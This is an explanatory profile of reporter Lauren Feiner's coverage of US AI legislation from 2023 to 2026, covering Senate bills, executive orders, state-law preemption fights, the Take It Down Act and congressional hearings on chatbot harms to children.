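# Lauren Feiner's reporting on AI legislation and tech policy

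## From CNBC to The Verge: Washington's first attempts to regulate AI, 2023 to 2024

Lauren Feiner is the senior policy reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site, and writes from Washington about how Congress, the courts and federal agencies deal with the technology industry. Since 2023, her work has increasingly covered artificial intelligence, including Senate bills, presidential orders, deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, videos and recordings that appear to show a real person) and relations between AI companies and the White House. Congress has produced many proposals on AI in those years but very few laws, so a reporter on this beat often covers things that have not happened yet, such as committee votes, drafts and fines that agencies want to impose.

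Feiner spent five years at CNBC before joining The Verge. Feiner's Verge biography lists coverage of the Google search antitrust trial, industry lobbying, Supreme Court cases about technology, and "many efforts" to enact laws on privacy, antitrust and content moderation, which is how online platforms decide what to take down or leave up. Content moderation also falls under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. Feiner moved to The Verge between November 2023, when CNBC was still running Feiner's byline, and May 2024. The CNBC beat was good preparation for covering AI legislation, since Congress had spent years debating privacy and antitrust bills for the technology industry without passing the main ones.

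Feiner writes both full-length articles and short posts for The Verge. The articles usually rest on Feiner's own reading of bills, attendance at events or interviews. The posts are a few sentences long and mostly relay another outlet's report. In mid-2024, for instance, Feiner used short posts to share a WIRED investigation of police drones in a California city and a Wall Street Journal report on a New York bill about recommendation algorithms and children. Such posts show what Feiner thought readers should know about, but they deserve different weight from the articles because the reporting is someone else's.

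Some of Feiner's short posts draw directly on primary sources, including one on the American Privacy Rights Act. When the bill appeared in April 2024, it seemed to her the most promising privacy bill in some time. By June, a new draft no longer included language on data-driven discrimination or AI impact assessments, which would have required companies to examine their systems for harm. Feiner quoted the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which said the draft failed at the core purpose of privacy. The bill never became law.

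Much of this reporting involves procedure. A US bill starts in the House of Representatives or the Senate, where it first goes to a committee that handles the subject. Most bills go no further. If the committee approves the bill, it can go to the full chamber, though in the Senate a minority can usually block it unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The other chamber must pass the same text, and the president then signs or vetoes it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends has to start again. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies and does not go through Congress. It rests on powers that the Constitution or existing laws already grant. It cannot appropriate new money, and a later president can revoke it.

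### The Senate's opening year

Three Senate events in 2023 set up the debate that Feiner later covered at The Verge. CNBC followed the story, but no article on these events has a confirmed Feiner byline.

The first was a hearing on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman asked the senators to regulate the industry and called government action "critical" for limiting the dangers of AI as it grows more capable. O'Brien (2023) focused on that request in an Associated Press report, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, and credited CNBC, without naming a reporter, for lawmakers' reactions to a dinner with Altman the night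 before the hearing.

Altman's emphasis had shifted away from the request by the time he next testified in Congress, in May 2025. The hearing focused on competition with China, and Altman stressed that ill-considered rules must not leave American AI "slowed down", according to Fortune (2025).

On 21 June 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, presented a plan called SAFE Innovation. Axios (2023) listed its five pillars: security, accountability, foundations (his term for democratic values), explainability (companies should be able to say how an algorithm reached an answer) and innovation. The plan contained no bill. Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI and proposed a series of "forums" with experts instead, after which committee chairs would still have to write the legislation.

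The first AI Insight Forum met behind closed doors on 13 September 2023. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman attended, along with labour and civil rights leaders. The public had to rely on what participants chose to tell reporters afterwards, and Schumer said the most. In remarks published by Senate Democrats, he said he had asked everyone in the room whether government had a part to play in regulating AI, and every hand went up. This showed only limited agreement, because the question didn't cover which rules to adopt, whom they would apply to or who would enforce them. Schumer also said one participant had called for $32 billion for innovation, a figure that reappeared the following spring. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to the session being private.

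### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden acted before Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, describes AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. It also required large agencies to appoint chief AI officers, the Department of Homeland Security to write security guidelines, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, to extend its guidance on AI risk to generative systems. The order promoted watermarks for AI-made content. It did not include the licensing of advanced models that Altman had supported, ban high-risk uses, or require companies to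 disclose their training data.

On 2 November 2023, days after Biden signed his AI order, CNBC published an article by Feiner and a colleague, Hayden Field, on the reaction to it. The headline began "Biden's AI order didn't go far enough to address fairness" and went on to call the order a good first step, attributing both judgements to advocates. Most attention was on safety tests and the race to build larger models, but Feiner and Field asked civil rights organisations what the order would do about discrimination, for example by algorithms that screen job applicants or help police pick suspects.

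Leaders of several groups praised the order's fairness provisions but said it did too little, and they asked Congress for more. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had also attended Schumer's first forum, wanted lawmakers to make sure that innovation leaves people "more fair, just, and prosperous, rather than surveilled, silenced, and stereotyped". A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the order's measures against discrimination but worried about its sections on law enforcement and national security. In the same weeks, trade groups including NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the order did too much. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had described the plan as "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures".

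The advocates' appeal to Congress proved important when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed a replacement directing agencies to revise or rescind policies made under the original. Some institutions survived, including the AI Safety Institute, a model-testing body in the Commerce Department that was later renamed. The reporting duty for developers ended with the order because it had never been written into statute.

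### A roadmap and three bills on the same day

Feiner was at The Verge by 15 May 2024, when Schumer and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, released a "roadmap" for AI policy. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) traces the roadmap to nine forums in the autumn of 2023 and a series of off-the-record briefings. The Senate Rules Committee voted on three bills about AI and elections the same day.

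Feiner covered the vote in *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*. A hurried reader could take the headline for news of a new law, but Feiner explained in the second sentence that the bills still had to pass the House and the full Senate. With elections due in November, Feiner called this a "time crunch". The next two sentences described the roadmap as a document that set priorities and left committees to write the bills. Feiner was right to lead with the concrete but narrow bills and treat the much larger roadmap as context, given how little law came out of it.

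The Verge's longer account of the roadmap, *Senate unveils $32 billion roadmap for regulating AI*, has no confirmed Feiner byline. Its headline is somewhat misleading, because the $32 billion was a minimum yearly sum for non-defence AI research and development, including chips and the facilities NIST uses for testing. Most of it had little to do with regulation. The senators were cautious about regulation itself. They asked for a framework to decide when a model needs a safety evaluation, whereas some existing bills would have required evaluations immediately, and they left copyright for others to consider.

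The article then gave four outside reactions. Dana Rao, general counsel of the software company Adobe and a participant in the forums, called the roadmap an encouraging start. Amba Kak of AI Now, a policy research group, said a "long list of proposals" was "no substitute for enforceable law", and feared that the money would strengthen the companies that already own the computing infrastructure. Rashad Robinson of the civil rights group Color of Change accused Schumer of not taking AI seriously. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies warned that Congress often authorises spending in one law and never appropriates the money in another. The article introduced the critics as people worried about the cost of regulation, but that description fits none of them well. Kak worried about who would receive the money, Kaushik worried about whether it would arrive, and Robinson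 wanted stronger rules.

That article's mix of one supporter, two critics and a sceptic roughly reflected overall opinion. Miller and Hendrix (2024) gathered a wider set of responses in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and found that praise came mainly from industry, including IBM's chief executive.

The three election bills differed a good deal in strength. One would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI-made audio, images or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, and would have let candidates have such material taken down, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024). Another would have required labels on political advertisements made with AI. The mildest would have directed two federal bodies to report on AI risks for election offices.

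| Bill | What it would have done | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-made depictions of federal candidates | 9–2 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require labels on AI-made political advertisements | 9–2 |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Produce a report and voluntary guidelines for election offices | 11–0 |

The vote counts, which come from BOOM's *US Senate Committee Advances Bills To Counter AI Manipulation In Elections*, were a better guide to the bills' prospects than the headline. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that Republicans on the panel supported only the voluntary guidelines and saw the other two bills as a threat to free speech. A bill that loses every Republican vote in committee has a poor chance in the full Senate, where 41 senators can block it. None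 of the three bills became law. Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee and led the push for the bills, posted Feiner's article on her Senate website.

### Rehearsing for deepfakes, and punishing one

Feiner's next election article, *Election officials are role-playing AI threats to keep them from undermining democracy* (2024), shifted from Congress to Arizona and appeared within a week of the committee vote. It is the most ambitious piece of Feiner's first months at The Verge, and the site commissioned photographs for it. The article opens in the second person, casting the reader as a county election official on Election Day. A familiar voice from the secretary of state's office calls to say that a court has ordered polling places to stay open until 9PM. Some hours later, someone emails to say that the call was fake and the polls must close at once, although it is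 only early afternoon. The sender also wants the results as soon as possible.

The scenario relies on more than a cloned voice. The call asks for something odd but lawful, and it succeeds because the official has spoken to this person before. The email then exploits the official's new suspicion of the call. The email's only giveaway is that it conflicts with the law, which requires officials to wait until an hour after the polls close, or until they have counted everything, before they submit results. Knowing this procedure protects the official much more than knowing about deepfakes.

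Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state, ran this exercise to let journalists experience how quickly officials have to decide. He is therefore both the article's central figure and the person who staged the scene it describes. The exercise is convincing evidence that such an attack could work, but it cannot show how likely one was, and the officials who design these exercises have reason to imagine the worst. Fontes had already tried out a deepfake of himself in 2023, according to a Politico report that Feiner's colleague Gaby Del Valle cited earlier in 2024.

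In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters began receiving calls in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Feiner reported on the case that August in an article for The Verge, "Telecom will pay $1 million over deepfake Joe Biden robocall". The article was based on an announcement by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay the $1 million to end the FCC's case against it. Feiner added that the FCC had identified a political consultant, Steve Kramer, as the person behind the calls and had proposed a separate fine of $6 million.

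The $1 million was half of what the commission had first proposed for Lingo, according to Del Valle's earlier report on the proposed fines. Still, it was an actual penalty for an election deepfake, and it required no new law. The FCC already had powers over telephone calls, and in February 2024 it had ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial or prerecorded voice" under existing robocall law. Those powers did not extend beyond the telephone network, so they would not have covered a fake video of a candidate on a social network. The Senate bills were meant to fill that gap.

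Feiner wrote three of the 25 items in The Verge's collected coverage of AI in the 2024 election. They cover the committee vote, the Arizona exercise and the Lingo settlement, and all three are about what public bodies could do in the time they had. Others at the site, including Del Valle, Mia Sato and Emma Roth, wrote about the fakes, the companies' policies and several of the FCC's other actions.

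Federal regulators could do rather little about AI in political advertisements. The FCC proposed that radio and television stations announce when a political advertisement contains AI-made material. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, voted on 19 September 2024 not to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements. It chose instead to explain how its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). That ban is narrow. Part of it, for example, covers a candidate who pretends to speak for an opponent in a damaging way. A group of House members from both parties then introduced the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person a right over their own voice and likeness. The bill's sponsors did not expect Congress to pass it that year,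 according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024).

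## Who may regulate AI: reporting on state laws and federal preemption, 2024 to 2026

While the Senate's election bills stalled, state legislatures wrote their own AI laws, which changed the debate in Washington. In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress mostly disagreed about what federal rules should contain. From 2025 they fought over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Feiner's byline is on at least two pieces about that fight, a July 2025 article on Trump's AI Action Plan and a short June 2026 post on a draft House bill. Hayden Field, who covered Biden's order with Feiner at CNBC, and Tina Nguyen wrote other pieces about it for The Verge. Some of the site's articles on the subject have no confirmed byline.

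The best-known state bill was California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which has similar requirements for safety plans and quick incident reporting.

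### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, late changes applied the ban to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The ban was still very broad, since an automated decision system can be fairly ordinary software that sorts loan or job applications.

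Supporters mainly argued that a patchwork of state rules would be costly to follow and would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. Both arguments have recurred with every later proposal. Field (2025), in *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*, quoted Jutta Williams, who had worked on compliance at Google and Meta, on the cost and confusion of fragmented rules. OpenAI lobbied for a moratorium by pointing to SB 1047, a bill that never took effect. Field also reported that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 but states had enacted just over 75, contrary to supporters' frequent claim that about 1,000 state laws already regulated AI.

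Opponents worried that the moratorium would remove existing rules without replacing them. Amba Kak of AI Now, who had criticised the Senate's roadmap a year earlier, told Field that it meant "rolling back the very few protections we have", and she doubted that Congress would ever write a national standard. Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, expected healthcare and housing firms to call themselves AI companies to escape consumer protection law. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected that the bill contained no national standard. He accepted the case for one and proposed that it require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

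Ten years without state rules would be tolerable if Congress acted in the second year but very damaging if it never did, and Congress had spent the previous decade failing to pass a privacy law. Field gave critics more space than supporters, partly because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple did not respond to questions. The article also quoted the ban as worded before the House's late changes, so it left out the exemption for criminal laws, which would have weakened Kak's argument slightly.

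Senate rules keep provisions unrelated to the budget out of budget bills, so the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, changed the ban to a requirement that states refrain from regulating AI if they wanted certain federal broadband money. Nguyen reported in *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and early opponent of the ban, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn dropped the deal after Steve Bannon and other figures on the populist right attacked it for a day. Seventeen governors and 37 state attorneys general had already written to the Senate's Republican leader against the plan.

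At about 4:30 in the morning on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. Preemption had more support than the margin suggests. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the provision, and even Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who favored preemption had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to fail.

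### Feiner on the AI Action Plan

Three weeks later, the White House released its AI Action Plan. Feiner's *Trump unveils his plan to put AI in everything* covered it the same day, ahead of a speech Trump was to give that evening. The 28-page plan had three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Feiner more usefully sorted its contents by origin. She wrote that large parts repeated what both parties had long said about keeping America's lead in AI, while others came from the Trump administration's campaigns against diversity programmes and climate policy, and from the Republican attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

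Feiner reported that the plan would deny AI money to states whose rules "hinder the effectiveness" of a grant, and added that this was "effectively resurrecting" the failed moratorium. Her one sentence on this, in a short article, gave readers information they would not have found in the plan's three pillars. The comparison fits the Senate's version of the moratorium well, because that version also worked through federal money, but it fits the House's version less well because the House wanted a plain ban.

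The plan's wording is a little softer than Feiner's paraphrase. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the passage, which tells agencies with discretionary AI funding to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and to "limit funding" if the state's rules "may hinder" the funding's effectiveness. An agency could comply by reducing a grant rather than denying it. The plan also disclaimed any intent to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it did not define a prudent law or a burdensome one, so a state could not know in advance how its own law would be classed. That uncertainty may deter a legislature from passing a bill as much as a firm threat would, so Feiner's stronger phrase captured the likely effect.

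The article quotes only the administration's plan and its introduction, which is signed by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The scepticism is Feiner's own. She remarks, for example, that the government had not yet clearly defined the "objective" AI systems it wanted to buy. This approach is reasonable for a same-day article, but it leaves out the states' and the industry's sides of the argument.

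A longer follow-up in The Verge, *Breaking down Trump's big gift to the AI industry*, which has no confirmed Feiner byline, included reactions from industry and advocacy groups. It began with praise from NetChoice, a technology trade group, whose policy director said the plan focused on how government could help and otherwise "get out of the way". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the attention to bioweapons and cyberattacks but objected to relying on companies' voluntary promises. The follow-up also described another way the plan could affect state AI laws, by suggesting that the FCC examine whether they interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

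The follow-up improved on Feiner's article in one place. Both reported that the administration wanted to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Feiner repeated the plan's description, while the follow-up compared it with the guidance and noted that neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the main document, though a supplementary file discusses misinformation.

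### Cruz's waivers

Cruz proposed the 41-page SANDBOX Act in September 2025 (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*). A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules for a limited time. The bill concerned federal regulations and did not itself preempt state laws, but it was the first piece of a wider Senate framework in which Cruz also wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

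The Verge's *Ted Cruz's new bill would let AI companies set their own rules*, another article without a confirmed Feiner byline, explained how a company would get a waiver. The company would name the regulation that stood in the way of its AI product, request an exemption or modification, and disclose how it planned to limit safety and financial risks to consumers. The agency responsible for the regulation, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for children's online privacy, would then decide. If the agency did not answer within 90 days, the company would get the waiver automatically. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which could overrule the agency.

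According to the headline, companies could set their own rules "for up to 10 years". The ten-year figure is right. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, quotes the bill as offering a "waiver or modification of one or more covered provisions" for two years, renewable up to four times. "Set their own rules" goes too far, because a company would have had to apply for relief from particular provisions and an agency could have refused. The article's better criticism, made in the body, was that a short-staffed agency would grant waivers just by falling behind, and that a company with allies in the White House would have a second chance after a refusal.

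The article quoted two critics, the Tech Oversight Project and the consumer group Public Citizen, and no supporter. Cruz's case was easy to find in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, where he argued that developers needed room to test products without "outdated or inflexible federal rules" and that the bill had safeguards against fraud and risks to health and safety. The Verge also reported that Texas, Cruz's state, had created a similar sandbox that June and limited it to 36 months.

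### The December order

Republicans tried again in the autumn to pass a moratorium, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) described it in the opening sentence as an order "to override state AI laws". The Verge's *Trump signs AI executive order pushing to ban state laws* was more precise, stating in its second sentence that the order alone cannot override state laws. This distinction is central to the dispute because displacing state laws outright would require an act of Congress. The byline of the Verge article is again unconfirmed.

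The order drew on the existing powers of several agencies at once:

- The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
- The Commerce Department lists the conflicting laws within 90 days and identifies states that could lose money from a federal programme for rural broadband.
- The FTC issues a statement on when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law.
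- The FCC considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones.

The FTC's role rests on the administration's theory that a state can force a company to deceive its customers by requiring it to adjust its model so that the results do not disadvantage a protected group. On this theory, the adjustment can make a truthful answer false, and because federal law forbids deception, it overrides the state's requirement. The order applied this reasoning to Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The theory assumes that the unadjusted answer was true, which Colorado is unlikely to accept, and an FTC policy statement would not bind courts.

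A state confident of winning in court could still decide that a new AI law was not worth risking the broadband money for its rural internet programme. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought the order might already have had such an effect, because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, took action on the RAISE Act on the day Trump signed the order. The timing is suggestive, but companies had been lobbying Hochul for months, and she signed an amended version of the act later that month.

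The Verge's article mentioned a "notable, and vague, carve-out" for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The carve-out limits what the White House may recommend to Congress, but not whom the task force may sue. Fortune (2026) later reported a broader assurance that the White House would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the order's use of Colorado's law as an example, since it is a consumer protection law.

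The Verge's article quoted Trump's argument at length, including his warning that needing approval from 50 states would destroy AI "in its infancy" if Washington did not step in. It mentioned no state officials or outside lawyers, but devoted a paragraph to the influence of Sacks, who stood behind Trump at the signing. Axios paid more attention to the split among Trump's supporters, reporting that populists had taken two alternative drafts to the White House that week without success.

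### A three-year version

The administration still needed Congress, and Kim and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* that in March 2026 it published a framework urging lawmakers to "preempt state AI laws" that it considered too burdensome. By June the White House was negotiating a trade, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. In return for preemption, it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, the voice and likeness bill that had failed to advance in 2024. Free speech groups objected.

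On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Feiner covered it in a two-sentence post headlined "A new bipartisan framework could preempt state AI laws for three years". She credited Politico for the news of the "highly anticipated" 269-page draft, which was meant to start a discussion. She also cited the sponsors' argument, from their Bloomberg Law article, that a national standard was necessary to extend protections across state lines.

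Feiner was right about the length of the ban and right to write "could". Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that the sponsors wanted comments before they formally introduced a bill. But her phrase "state AI laws" covers more than the draft does. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the text as barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would cover laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate the companies that build frontier models. State laws on how employers use AI to choose staff, or on what people do with deepfakes, would seem to survive. The 2025 moratorium would have threatened many of those laws too, so a reader who knew only Feiner's headline could mistake the new draft for a shorter version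 of the old ban.

The post also left out what states would get in return. Law360 reported that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, which is close to what Amodei had asked for a year earlier. This requirement was the main difference from the moratorium and made the draft harder to dismiss, but the draft was still unpopular. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition among industry, civil society and labour groups, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Feiner's two-sentence post had room only for the sponsors, so it left out the debate that would decide the bill's future.

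ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after the order. In the same period, Feiner wrote a short post on a New York bill about chatbots for minors. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reported that Illinois had become the third state with a frontier safety law. The law resembles those of California and New York but adds compulsory outside audits from 2028, which SB 1047 had proposed before it failed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, reasoning that a few large states could in effect set a national standard. The similarity of the state laws weakens the patchwork argument, at least for frontier models, because three similar laws are much easier to follow than 50 different ones. Engine, which represents startups, still complained that rules for the largest models affect the small companies that build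 on them.

At the start of December 2026, preemption still rested on Trump's order. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from late October, reported that the US still had no comprehensive federal AI law and that the fight over Colorado's law had reached the courts. EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since the order and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The current Congress has until 3 January 2027 to pass a preemption bill.

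## Deepfakes, chatbots and children: reporting on harm to individuals, 2024 to 2026

The Take It Down Act is the main exception to Congress's failure to pass laws on AI. It deals with nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means real or AI-made sexual images of a person shared without that person's consent. Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and its most disputed provision took effect on 19 May 2026. Feiner (2026) covered the law that morning in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*. It is her fullest article on what AI can do to individuals, and it is openly pessimistic about a law that almost nobody in Congress opposed.

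One part of the Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, and it took effect as soon as Trump signed. Almost every state already had some criminal law on deepfakes, according to the IAPP, so this part changed less than it might seem. The other part requires online platforms to give people a way to request the removal of such images. Platforms must take down an image, along with any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this requirement and can seek civil penalties of more than $53,000 per violation. Victims cannot use the Act to sue a platform that ignores a request, so enforcement depends on the FTC's willingness to act.

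### Feiner's case against the takedown rule

Feiner reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok and Snap all backed the bill and expected to comply without trouble. Cindy Southworth, Meta's head of women's safety, said the company had already been complying for several months. Even X supported the law, which Feiner finds hard to reconcile with its record. In 2024 X let sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread, and more recently its chatbot, Grok, undressed people in photographs at users' request. According to a New York Times analysis Feiner cites, Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

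She then turns to over-removal, which could happen even if everyone acts in good faith. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves up a prohibited image but very little if it takes down a lawful one, because the Act protects good-faith removals. With 48 hours to decide, a platform is safest removing whatever someone complains about. Feiner gives this argument one sentence and no example. Copyright law has had a similar notice system since 1998, and an example of its abuse would have made the danger easier to judge.

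Another worry is that the FTC will enforce the law selectively, pursuing platforms the president dislikes and leaving friendly ones alone. In March 2025 Trump told Congress "I'm going to use that bill for myself", adding that nobody gets treated worse online. Feiner calls this a quip, and it may have been only that. But she also points to the signing ceremony, where Trump praised Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of X, while X's owner, Elon Musk, was working for the administration.

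All of that is circumstantial, as it had to be on the first day of enforcement. Feiner gave a stronger reason for concern two weeks later in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (June 2026), an article about an FTC competition inquiry. It points out that the commission had only two members, both Republicans, so no minority commissioner could object if it quietly dropped a case. That also applies to deepfake complaints, and the point would have strengthened the May article.

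Feiner takes most of the argument from Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based sexual abuse. Franks is a good choice of critic because she works on behalf of victims. She called Trump's praise of Yaccarino "the opposite of what is true" and expected the administration to use the law "to settle personal scores". She also feared that large platforms, which usually attack new rules as a burden on free speech, had accepted this one because they knew the FTC would never use it against them.

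Franks thought the worst outcome would be a law that is a "paper tiger" for the worst offenders but is used against unpopular sites. She named Wikipedia as a possible target, and she worried about material for young people exploring their gender or sexuality. A court might rule that such material falls outside the Act, but by then platforms would already know what the government wanted removed. A regulator that picks its targets could enforce the law too little against the worst offenders and too much against unpopular sites.

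Franks's inference from the companies' calm is less convincing. Large platforms may accept the rule simply because they already remove NCII and can afford the staff to do it, which is roughly what Meta told Feiner. That explanation doesn't require an understanding with the White House, but it does suggest that the rule will burden small sites most, which lends some support to the other half of Franks's argument.

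Feiner ends with the law's gaps. Some of Grok's images may not be explicit enough to count as NCII. Nobody yet knows whether the owner of an AI tool could be criminally liable as the "creator" of an image, or whether the takedown duty covers images users generate in private. The Act could therefore lead platforms to delete lawful posts while failing to address the best-known recent abuse. This is the most useful part of the article because the analysis rests on the law's wording and would hold under any president.

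### The supporters' case, and enforcement since

Feiner relied on the companies to make the case for the law, and they mostly talked about their own safety tools. She quoted no victims and none of the law's sponsors. Franks is the only independent expert she quoted at length, although Feiner noted that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute and Public Knowledge had published similar warnings about speech. Their agreement is more persuasive because those groups disagree about much else.

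The case for the law is that a criminal ban punishes the person who posted an image, often long afterwards, but leaves the image online. Section 230 also generally prevents a victim from suing the platform over a user's post. Ted Cruz, who sponsored the bill with Amy Klobuchar, often told the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who waited months for Snapchat to remove fake nudes of her. A 48-hour deadline for removal would have helped her more than any prosecution. The House passed the bill 409 to 2. When the FTC (2026) began enforcing the law, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made the same case, saying that the public, "especially children", would now have recourse against exploitation and extortion.

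The agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. Ferguson had already written to 15 large companies to remind them of the deadline. The FTC then warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The agency said these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. In the letters, FTC staff added that they had not formally determined that anyone had broken the law.

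These letters bear on two of the doubts in Feiner's article. They suggest that the agency reads the takedown duty broadly enough to cover AI tools, at least where the images appear on the company's own platform. The targets are also exactly the businesses that supporters had in mind, which counts a little against the fear of censorship. The letters don't show whether the FTC would fine a large platform with allies in the White House. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells people to file a complaint if the 48-hour deadline has passed. No FTC lawsuit or fine under the Act appears to have followed by the start of December.

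Prosecutors have gone further with the Act's criminal part. When Feiner wrote, the Justice Department counted one conviction, of an Ohio man who had made sexual deepfakes to harass people. In September, Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reported that James Strahler, very probably the same man, had received 15 years. His crimes involved real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum is two years per offence for images of adults and three for images of minors, so other charges probably account for much of his sentence. The Justice Department also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

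### Chatbots and children

In deepfake cases one person uses AI to hurt another, whereas in the chatbot cases parents allege that the product itself did the harm, usually to its user. Three parents testified about chatbots on 16 September 2025 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'*, called it the first major hearing on chatbot safety. The parents were Megan Garcia, who had sued the chatbot company Character.AI, Matthew Raine, who had sued OpenAI, and a mother who testified as Jane Doe. Their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after talking to chatbots, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025).

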